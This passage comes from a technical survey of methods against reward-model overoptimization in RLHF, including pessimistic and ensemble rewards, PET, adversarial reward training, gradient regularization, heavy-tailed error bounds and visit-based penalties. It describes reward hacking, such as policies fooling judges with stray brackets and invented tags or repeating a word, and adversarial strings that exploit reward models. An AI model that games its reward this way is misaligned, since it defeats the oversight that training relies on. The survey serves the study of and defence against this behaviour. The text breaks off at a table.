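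Many of the reward model's errors were on unsupported answers. Dai and colleagues compared answers produced during reinforcement learning with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. When the answers were supported, the reward model agreed with the gold model about which was better 75.91 percent of the time, about as often as on its test set. When they were unsupported, it agreed 58.10 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent from guessing. Unsupported answers became more common as training continued.

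The method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and calculates the other values normally. Some offline reinforcement learning methods apply the same rule to unlogged actions. The rule restricts the search by lowering values, but once the policy produces only supported tokens, it no longer affects the values of those tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages departures from the starting policy even where the reward model is reliable.

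Dai and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They compared it with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, PPO with a cap on the reward, and ensembles of four reward models that used either the worst-case or the variance-penalized score. With all three sizes of reward model, their method kept raising the gold score and reached the highest one. Most of the others overoptimized. With the largest reward model, their policy also had the best win rate against the starting model.

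The ensembles' poor results are consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensemble members share errors. They contradict Coste and colleagues' results less than they seem to, because conservative scores alone did not fully control PPO in that study either.

Gao and colleagues found a single curve relating KL divergence to the gold score, but they changed only the size of the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues compared their own method with KL penalties of several sizes. The penalized policies overoptimized at smaller KL divergences, while their method still improved at larger ones. The later test shows that two policies equally far from the starting model can have very different gold scores, depending partly on whether they have moved toward answers that the reward model can score reliably.

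This evidence is limited because the method's designers ran the comparison and relied mainly on a gold model, whose preferences are more consistent than people's. A policy can also develop a bad habit while using mostly supported tokens. For example, about 8 percent of the answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data were lists, so this could happen with a policy that wrote lists half the time.

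The method may also fail on unfamiliar prompts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's data may not support any answer to such a prompt, which would leave no reliable answers for the rule to favor. They leave this problem to future work.

### One formula for three ways of combining scores

Coste and colleagues presented the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty as three separate rules. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three from one formula. They treat the score of an answer as uncertain, with an ensemble giving several possible values. An adversary may shift probability toward the lower values, but it pays a cost of κ times the KL divergence between its probabilities and the original ones. The lowest total of average score and cost is

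r̃(x) = −κ·log E[exp(−r/κ)]

where E is the average over the possible scores r. If κ is very large, shifting the probabilities costs too much and the result is the mean. As κ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst case. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ.

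Suppose four of five reward models score an answer 3 and the fifth scores it −1. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 2.56.

| κ | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 |

The variance penalty is accurate when κ is large. At κ = 0.1 it gives −10.60, far below any of the five scores, while the full formula never goes below the lowest score. These five scores are far from normally distributed, which is likely when one reward model detects a problem that the others don't. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score when κ is small.

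The paper also derives a version with the opposite signs, using a Bayesian calculation with no adversary. This version raises the score of uncertain answers, so the pessimism comes from the decision to prepare for an adversary, not from uncertainty about the scores alone.

In this formula, the adversary can choose a different distortion for every answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) requires it to choose one reward model for all the answers. Suppose one plausible reward model scores two answers 1 and 3, and another scores them 3 and 1. Taking the lower score for each answer gives an average of 1, but each model gives the pair an average of 2, so requiring one model for all the answers is less pessimistic.

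Their method, AdvPO, also avoids the extra computation an ensemble requires. It estimates uncertainty from how far an answer's internal representation in the reward model lies from those of the training answers. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, so its guarantee may not hold for real ones. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO did better than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty methods in human-assisted evaluations. AdvPO also keeps a KL penalty, with a separate weight.

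Hahami and colleagues set κ equal to the KL weight β for simplicity, although the two are separate controls. The weight on the variance then becomes 1/(2β), so tightening the limit on the search also makes the predictor less cautious. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.2, for example, cuts the variance weight from 50 to 2.5. Coste and colleagues used a variance weight of 0.5 with a KL weight of 0.01, which is one hundredth of the 50 that the formula gives. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear whether a weight of 50 would work.

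The two controls also need separate settings because each can limit errors that the other misses. If all five reward models give a bad answer a score of 6, the formula returns 6 for every value of κ, and only a limit on the search can restrain the policy. A KL penalty does little to discourage a bad answer that is already common under the reference policy, but disagreement among the reward models can still lower its score.

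## Training a reward model against its own optimizer

In Coste and colleagues' test, even conservative ensembles needed a small KL penalty to keep PPO from overoptimizing. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to make the penalty unnecessary by training the reward model to be pessimistic. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), lowers the scores of answers found by best-of-N sampling, much as conservative objective models lower the scores of inputs found by gradient ascent.

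### Lowering the scores of the selected answers

PET starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to

minimize over r: V_r(best-of-N using r) − V_r(π_ref) + β·L_D(r)

V_r(π) is the average score r gives to policy π's answers, and L_D(r) is r's average prediction error on the preference data. The first two terms lower the scores of the best-of-N answers relative to those of the reference policy, and the third keeps r consistent with the data. Here β is the weight on fitting the data, not on a KL penalty, so a smaller β means more pessimism.

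At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of prompts. For each prompt, it picks one answer with best-of-64 and draws an ordinary answer from the reference policy. It then adjusts r to narrow the gap between the two answers' scores while still fitting the preference labels.

Training two networks against each other is often unstable because each must adapt as the other changes. Best-of-N avoids this problem. Given the same 64 draws, no selection rule can get a higher average score under r than taking the highest-scoring answer, so the adversary is always up to date with r and needs no training.

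A simple case shows how the data protect good answers. Suppose a table stores a separate score for each answer to a prompt, the data compare every answer with the same reference answer, and π_ref always gives that reference answer. A score gap Δ corresponds to a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Minimizing the objective gives

predicted win rate = observed win rate − π(a)/(β·D(a))

where π(a) is how often best-of-N selects answer a, and D(a) is the share of comparisons that include it. With β = 10, the value Xu and colleagues used, an answer that best-of-N always selects and that appears in half the comparisons loses 20 percentage points. If people preferred it 80 percent of the time, it still beats the reference answer with a predicted win rate of 60 percent. If it appears in only a tenth of the comparisons, the deduction would be 100 points. Its score then falls until best-of-N stops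 selecting it consistently.

As in conservative Q-learning, the deduction depends on how often the optimizer chooses an answer relative to how often that answer appears in the data. PET can therefore lower the score of a good answer that is rare in the data.

### The coverage condition

Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does almost as well as any other best-of-N policy that the data cover, provided both draw the same number of answers from the same language model. They measure coverage of a policy π by

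C(π) = max over r of [A*(π) − A_r(π)] / E_r

A*(π) is π's true average advantage over the reference policy, A_r(π) is its advantage according to r, and E_r is the root-mean-square error of r's score gaps on the pairs in the data. If the ratio is negative for every r, C(π) is zero. The theorem requires C(π) to be finite. If it is infinite, reward models can fit the data almost perfectly and still badly underestimate π's advantage.

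With n comparisons, the loss relative to π is, with high probability, at most

(1 + e^R)²·(C(π)² + 1)·√(6·log(M/δ)) / (4√n)

True and predicted scores must lie between −R and R. M measures how many different reward models the network could represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The first factor grows quickly with R, from about 14 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5, so the bound may be too loose to be informative in practice.

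The data need to cover only the comparison policy π well, not the policy that PET produces, because pessimism guards against overestimating the latter. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the true reward exactly. Xu and colleagues add that a KL penalty in the objective would loosen the bound, which they see as a reason to leave it out. But the theorem covers only best-of-N policies, while their main experiment uses PPO, which can move the policy much further from its starting point.

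### Removing the KL penalty

The experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. The policy and the reward model each had about a billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO against an ordinary reward model and a PET reward model, with and without a KL penalty. A language model with 32 billion parameters then judged each policy's summaries against the human ones. The starting policy won 25.6 percent of these comparisons.

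| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence with penalty | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward made the policy much worse than before training. The pessimistic reward prevented this collapse, even though the policy moved about ten times as far from the reference policy as it did with the penalty. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence doesn't by itself mean a policy is bad.

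The evidence that pessimism produces better policies is weaker. The best result with PET was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Averaged over two runs with different random seeds, PET scored 41.4 percent and the KL-penalized policy 40.5 percent. PET's advantage was clearer in a direct comparison, where the judge preferred its summaries to the KL-penalized policy's 57.2 percent of the time. PET won only 50.1 percent of the time in the first run against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the preference data without a separate reward model.

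Using both kinds of caution gave a worse result than using either alone. With the penalty, the pessimistic reward led to a lower win rate than the ordinary one at a similar KL divergence. This may be because PET also lowers the scores of good answers close to the reference policy, while the penalty keeps the policy from reaching good answers further away. Xu and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight, 0.05, so a smaller weight might have worked better with PET.

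The success without a penalty is surprising because the training adversary, best-of-64 sampling, was so weak. Its KL divergence from the policy it samples from is at most about 3.2 nats, while PPO reached 114 nats from the reference policy. So the reward model held up against a different optimizer that went much further. Conservative objective models often lost their advantage when the optimizer changed, so this result needs testing on larger models and with other optimizers before anyone relies on it.

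Xu and colleagues also used the PET reward model for best-of-N itself, with the same N in training and selection:

| Reward model | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

PET did better than the ordinary reward model at every N, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points at N = 16 to 2.6 at N = 128. The ordinary model didn't overoptimize in this range, since its win rate was highest at N = 128. PET's advantage must therefore come at least partly from ranking ordinary samples better. These results don't show whether PET would resist overoptimization at a much larger N.

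In a second task, the policy had to continue IMDB movie reviews in a positive tone. The language model that labelled the training preferences also scored the results, so the experiment measured the true score exactly. PET with unpenalized PPO scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. Adding a second seed lowered PET's average to 96.1, which implies that the second run scored about 93.9. That is above the KL-penalized average of 92.0 but below DPO's 95.0.

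Both tasks used prompts similar to those in training. PET lowers scores only on answers to prompts from its training data, and its theorem assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution. A reward model fine-tuned on Reddit posts gets no direct training on contracts, for example, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its pessimism would carry over to them.

### Stronger adversaries

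Best-of-64 can find only errors that appear fairly often in ordinary samples. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The target must also score each answer above its average for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt.

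The attacker found different errors in three large reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the reward model.

Adv-RM then adds about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data as rejected answers, paired with above-average answers from the starting policy, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. On real preference data, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, however, the policy's highest score was only slightly better. Adversarial training therefore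 mainly made it less important to stop at the right time, and it took about three times as much compute.

Adv-RM trains on the attacks without human labels. It assumes that an answer is bad when the second reward model scores it very low, so it can miss errors that both reward models share. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement is useful mainly when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 among ordinary answers but −0.70 among the attacker's answers. An uncertainty penalty may therefore add noise while the policy is still close to its starting point, even if it helps later.

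A reward model trained to resist one attack can still be vulnerable to others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried to edit rejected answers so that a reward model scored them above the preferred ones, using up to 512 steps per attack. Training the reward model against word swaps guided by its own gradients lowered the success rate of those swaps from 95.3 to 68.3 percent. But it lowered the success rate of plausible substitutions proposed by another language model only from 99.3 to 97.0 percent. Combining four kinds of adversarial training left that rate at 97.0 percent, although the attack needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues warn that a test with too few steps can make a reward model look much safer than it is.

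An 8-billion-parameter policy did modestly better when trained with the reward model from the combined training than with an ordinary one. When both policies were trained with a KL weight of 0.01, a language model judge preferred the new policy's answers 46.3 percent of the time and the other policy's 42.6 percent of the time, with ties for the rest. The new policy also stayed closer to the reference policy. Because both policies had a KL penalty, this test doesn't show whether the penalty had become unnecessary.

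*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) extends the search to strings that aren't natural language, which Adv-RM's attacker isn't designed to produce. A policy that starts out writing fluent text may never reach such strings, but without a KL penalty, the reward model is the only part of the objective that keeps it fluent.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

Caution can also go into the optimizer without limiting its distance from the reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model unchanged and train the policy to

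maximize over π: E_π[r(x)] − γ·‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the average predicted score with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change to the policy would change its score a lot.

The method assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, so if a reward model gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers, at least one score must be wrong. A broad peak in the predicted score is therefore more likely than a sharp one to reflect real quality. If one of two equally high peaks curves ten times as sharply, its gradient is ten times as large at the same small distance from the top, and the penalty is 100 times as large. The penalty is zero at the top of either peak, so it works by steering the policy toward broad peaks during training.

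To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again using the same sampled answers. In one experiment, this increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the method against a KL penalty on two tasks. In AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training preferences and later judged the answers against reference answers. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small language model with access to the correct solutions scored the answers during training, and a fixed rule then measured the true accuracy.

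| Task and policy size | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

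Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every row. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure with two more seeds for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and gradient regularization beat the KL penalty both times. In one of those runs, a KL penalty with a regularly updated reference policy did better than either.

The AlpacaFarm runs stopped early based on their training win rates, so they show how good each method can get but not how it behaves if optimization continues. The mathematics runs are a better test of overoptimization. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew as this began, which suggests that engineers could use it as a warning sign when they can't measure the true score. The comparison between the two penalties wasn't entirely even. Ackermann and colleagues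 didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and report only one for the KL penalty.

A separate test with a gold reward model supports the proposed explanation more directly. With strong gradient regularization, the reward model was more accurate on the policy's new answers than on the starting policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues didn't see this with a KL penalty.

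The mathematical argument applies to policies that choose continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not to language models that choose discrete tokens. It also assumes gradual change, which is doubtful in mathematics, where a single wrong digit makes an answer incorrect. A reward model can also be wrong over a broad region. The reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study favoured longer summaries, and if such a preference increases smoothly with length, there may be no sharp peak for the method to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could then make reward hacking worse, although they didn't observe this in their experiments.

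## When the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed: KL against chi-squared penalties

Most of the optimizer-side methods described so far use KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. How well this works depends on how quickly the predictor's errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high predicted score while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

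### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus an error. The error distribution has a light tail if the chance that the error exceeds t falls at least as fast as an exponential such as e^(−t) as t grows, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Normally distributed errors have light tails.

Light and heavy tails differ greatly even at moderate values. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), which is a light tail, an error above 10 occurs about once in 22,000 draws and an error above 100 practically never occurs. If the probability is 1/t³, a heavy tail, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 draws and an error above 100 once in a million.

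### Unlimited score at almost no KL cost

With a tail of 1/t³, the predictor overrates an output from the reference policy by more than 10,000 points once in a trillion draws. If a new policy produces such outputs 0.1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, the average predicted score rises by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points.

The new policy makes these outputs a billion times as likely as the reference policy does. KL divergence takes the logarithm of that ratio, about 20.7, and weights it by the outputs' probability under the new policy, 0.001. After a small correction for the other outputs, the total is about 0.02 nats. The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared probability ratio under the reference policy, minus 1. Here the squared ratio is a billion squared, and its weight is the outputs' probability under the reference policy, one in a trillion,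 so the divergence is about one million.

The same gain becomes cheaper in KL terms as the errors get more extreme:

| Errors targeted | Probability moved | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

Every row raises the average predicted score by at least 10 points. Going down the table, the probability moved shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm of the ratio grows only slowly, so their product goes to zero, and so does the KL divergence. With a tail of e^(−t), the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the KL divergence needed for the same gain would approach 10 nats.

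If the true score has light tails, a policy this close to the reference policy must also have almost the same average true score, so the optimization has achieved almost nothing, however high the predicted score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although the policy needn't be worse than the reference policy.

The proof extends to language models, where the policy chooses one token at a time. The policy can produce any distribution over complete answers by adjusting its token probabilities, including the one constructed in the proof.

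The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that a fixed penalty weight would more likely lead to a large KL divergence and a large predicted score, and the true score might then rise too. They worry more about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it at a target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the predictor and how severely. Under a cap, it can raise its predicted score by exploiting larger errors, but must then exploit them less often or give up some quality. Once the predicted score is very high, the policy loses less by giving up quality.

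To see whether this could happen in practice, they trained a one-billion-parameter language model using PPO and a KL target of 0.5. A reward model supplied the "true" score, and the predicted score was that score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" a little too often. By the end, it mostly repeated the word, and the predicted score had passed one billion.

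Capping the scores would have prevented this. With a cap of 100 points in the example above, a gain of about 10 points requires roughly 1 nat of KL divergence, because about a tenth of the outputs must reach the cap. A cap is a crude way to make the predictor conservative, and it also removes real differences between very good outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true returns are heavy-tailed. Capping its rewards removes any incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

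### When a weaker penalty helps

Light-tailed errors can lead to the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues assume that the error and the true score are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true score has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the average true score grows without limit as the weight β on the KL penalty goes to zero.

The exact solution to the KL-penalized problem multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), which is exp(true score/β) times exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true score, the second factor is the same on average for good and bad outputs, so it cancels. The optimized policy then has the same distribution of true scores as it would if the predictor made no errors. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite, so the factor no longer cancels.

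Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true quality. In their counterexample, the true score follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with true scores between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. Nearly all outputs with a predicted score above 6 are then mediocre ones with a large positive error. As the threshold rises further, the average true score never goes above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

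Dependence could also explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models appear to have light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that raise a reward model's errors may also make answers worse.

Heavy-tailed errors can also make other kinds of search fail. Kwa and colleagues study a system that accepts only outputs with a predicted score above a threshold. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true score, and the true score has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true score returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. A high predicted score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from a good output. If the errors are independent but their tails fall faster than any exponential, the average true score rises without limit.

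They checked this by simulating best-of-N with N up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true score kept rising. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it usually rose until N was between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined. With Lévy-distributed errors, whose tail is so heavy that their mean is infinite, selection never raised the true score noticeably. In the other simulations, the errors had half the standard deviation of the true scores, so a predictor can be fairly accurate on ordinary outputs and still fail under strong selection.

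### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used the scores because the errors aren't directly observable. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, because an extreme error could in principle cancel an extreme true score.

They first had the reward models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were inconclusive. For a more realistic test, they sampled 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model and scored them with Starling. These scores also looked approximately normal. The Hill estimator, a standard estimate of how slowly the largest values become rarer, should stabilize if the tail is heavy, but it did not.

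Random samples reveal little about events much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same KL divergence, a policy could choose only from the top 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary outputs.

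This search therefore found no way to exploit Starling at a small KL divergence. A better search might, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A language model has a finite set of possible answers, so their scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense. The practical question is whether the scores behave that way over the range the optimizer can reach.

More recent work supports the finding about ordinary text. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that common open reward models often give approximately light-tailed scores on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to alter the rewards or attack the reward models with chosen tokens.

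### From average error to a guarantee

A chi-squared limit is useful even when errors have light tails. Let e(x) be the error on output x, and let w(x) = π(x)/π_ref(x) be the ratio between its new and reference probabilities. Averaging the error over the new policy gives the same result as weighting each error by w and averaging over the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the mean squares of its factors, so

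E_π[e] = E_ref[w·e] ≤ √(E_ref[e²] · E_ref[w²])

E_ref[e²] is the predictor's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. E_ref[w²] is the mean squared probability ratio, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves the inequality in this form.

The new policy's average true score is therefore at least its average predicted score minus the right-hand side. If the root-mean-square error is 0.5 and the mean squared ratio is 4, the predictor overrates the new policy by at most 1 point on average. This bound holds for every policy within the limit, including the one that exploits the predictor most, so a stronger search can't weaken it. The bound also doesn't require errors to be independent of true scores.

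An ordinary held-out test on the reference policy's outputs can estimate the first factor. Like the quantilizer's bound, the inequality then turns accuracy on those outputs into a guarantee about the optimized policy. Such a test can't validate a pessimistic predictor, whose scores must be low enough even on outputs that the reference policy almost never produces.

In the earlier example with four outputs, the predictor's root-mean-square error is about 0.35, all of it from the rare output D. Optimizing with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 made D about 730 times as likely, which gives a mean squared ratio of about 531. The bound on the average error is then 8.0 points, almost exactly the gap between the predicted average of 5.1 and the true average of −2.9.

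A chi-squared limit would have changed that policy considerably. Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under such a limit multiplies each reference probability by the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold, or by zero if the score falls below it. Above the threshold, the weight therefore grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The table compares the two policies at the same average predicted score.

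| Limit | Average predicted score | Chance of D | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 2.3 | 6% | 1.6 |
| Chi-squared limit, threshold 0.93 | 2.3 | 0.9% | 2.2 |

For the trained language models in earlier tests, the guarantee would usually be too weak to help. The logarithm of the mean squared ratio is never smaller than the KL divergence. Xu and colleagues' policy, trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, reached a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, so its mean squared ratio was at least e^9.2, or about 10,000. The bound would then allow an average error of at least 100 times the root-mean-square error. The guarantee is useful only if the policy stays much closer to the reference policy.

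As with a quantilizer, the held-out test has to be large enough to find rare errors. It also has to use the right prompts, because a reward model's error on news summaries doesn't give the bound for contract summaries, even before optimization. One solution is to measure the error on the reference policy's contract summaries, which doesn't require any outputs from the optimized policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* instead compares the policy's distribution with the training data, so a change of prompts can increase the divergence too. If contracts made up 0.1 percent of the training data and all of the new prompts, the change in prompts alone would give a mean squared ratio of 1,000. If the training data contained no contracts, the ratio would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

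### When chi-squared isn't enough

The bound requires a finite mean squared error. Errors with a tail of 1/t³ meet this condition, with a variance of 0.75. The policy then needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 133 to raise the average error by 10 points, whichever outputs it targets. This follows from a version of the inequality that bounds changes in the average.

With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the average error is finite but the mean squared error isn't, so the construction also gets around a chi-squared limit. Moving 0.1 percent of the probability onto errors above 10,000 produces a chi-squared divergence of 1. Moving 0.00001 percent onto errors above 100 million gives at least the same 10-point gain with a divergence of only 0.01. A held-out test might not reveal the problem, because the mean squared error in any finite sample is finite.

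Rényi divergences offer stricter limits. For an order α above 1, the divergence is

D_α = log(E_ref[w^α]) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio between the two distributions, which a quantilizer caps. Higher orders require weaker assumptions about the predictor's error e. Order α requires |e|^(α/(α−1)) to have a finite average. For order 4 the exponent is 4/3, so the average is finite even when the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t^1.5. A cap on the largest ratio requires only that |e| have a finite average.

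Zhang and colleagues study intermediate tails, which fall like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. These are heavy when θ is below 1 but still much lighter than 1/t³. For rewards with these tails, any limit on a divergence of order above 1 keeps the gain in predicted score finite, and the bound grows roughly like the divergence to the power 1/θ. With θ = 0.5, doubling a large divergence about quadruples the bound. The theorem doesn't cover power-law tails such as 1/t³. It also bounds only the predicted gain, so it rules out the unlimited inflation in the construction but doesn't show that the true score improves.

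They also trained language models with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with rewards vulnerable to chosen token sequences. They report that in both cases, higher-order limits reduced the extreme scores and brought the predicted reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. These results support using stronger limits for language models too, but the heavy tails were created deliberately, so we can't infer how often ordinary reward models have them.

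### Limiting actions or visited states

A limit on an agent that takes many steps can apply to its actions in each state or to the states it visits. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for limiting the states it visits. Like Karwowski and colleagues, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and compare these frequencies with the reference policy's.

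Small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in which states the agent visits. Suppose that at each step, the reference policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving a safe state for good, and a new policy has a 2 percent chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only about 0.004 nats per step, but after 100 steps, the chance that the agent has left rises from 63 to 87 percent. If the predictor overrates the state the agent moves to, limiting the change in action probabilities may do little to stop the policy from exploiting that error.

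Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward, however the penalty is scaled. The family includes both KL and chi-squared. For visits, they prove a guarantee based on the correlation ρ between predicted and true rewards under the reference policy:

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[predicted gain/σ_pred − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

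Here σ_true and σ_pred are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between visits. If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the predicted reward rises by σ_pred, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5σ_true. The proof applies the same inequality as before to the part of the predicted reward that the true reward doesn't explain. If a learned predictor's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 1 − ε.

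The guarantee can show that a policy is no worse than the reference policy, but it can't always show that a policy is better. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where a better policy exists but the right-hand side is never positive.

When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, limiting its actions is the same as limiting which states it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

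### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these limits in five environments where unrestricted optimization lowers the true reward:

- In a traffic simulator, the predicted reward is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. An unrestricted policy stops a car on the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway keeps moving while the cars behind it wait.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the predicted reward leaves out the political cost.
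- In a simulator of patients with diabetes, the policy controls insulin doses. The predicted reward puts the cost of insulin first, while the true reward measures the patient's health.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.
- In a language-model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the predicted reward and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

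Only the language-model test uses a learned predictor. The other four environments come from earlier research and use hand-written predicted rewards, although the theory applies equally to both.

Visit frequencies are too complicated to calculate directly, so the team trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the log of the probability ratio. The algorithm then uses PPO to train the policy on the predicted reward minus a penalty based on this estimate.

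The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the penalty strength that worked best for each method. For the KL limits on visits in the tomato grid, the table uses the best values from the paper's full results, which are higher than those in the paper's summary.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato grid | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
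| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
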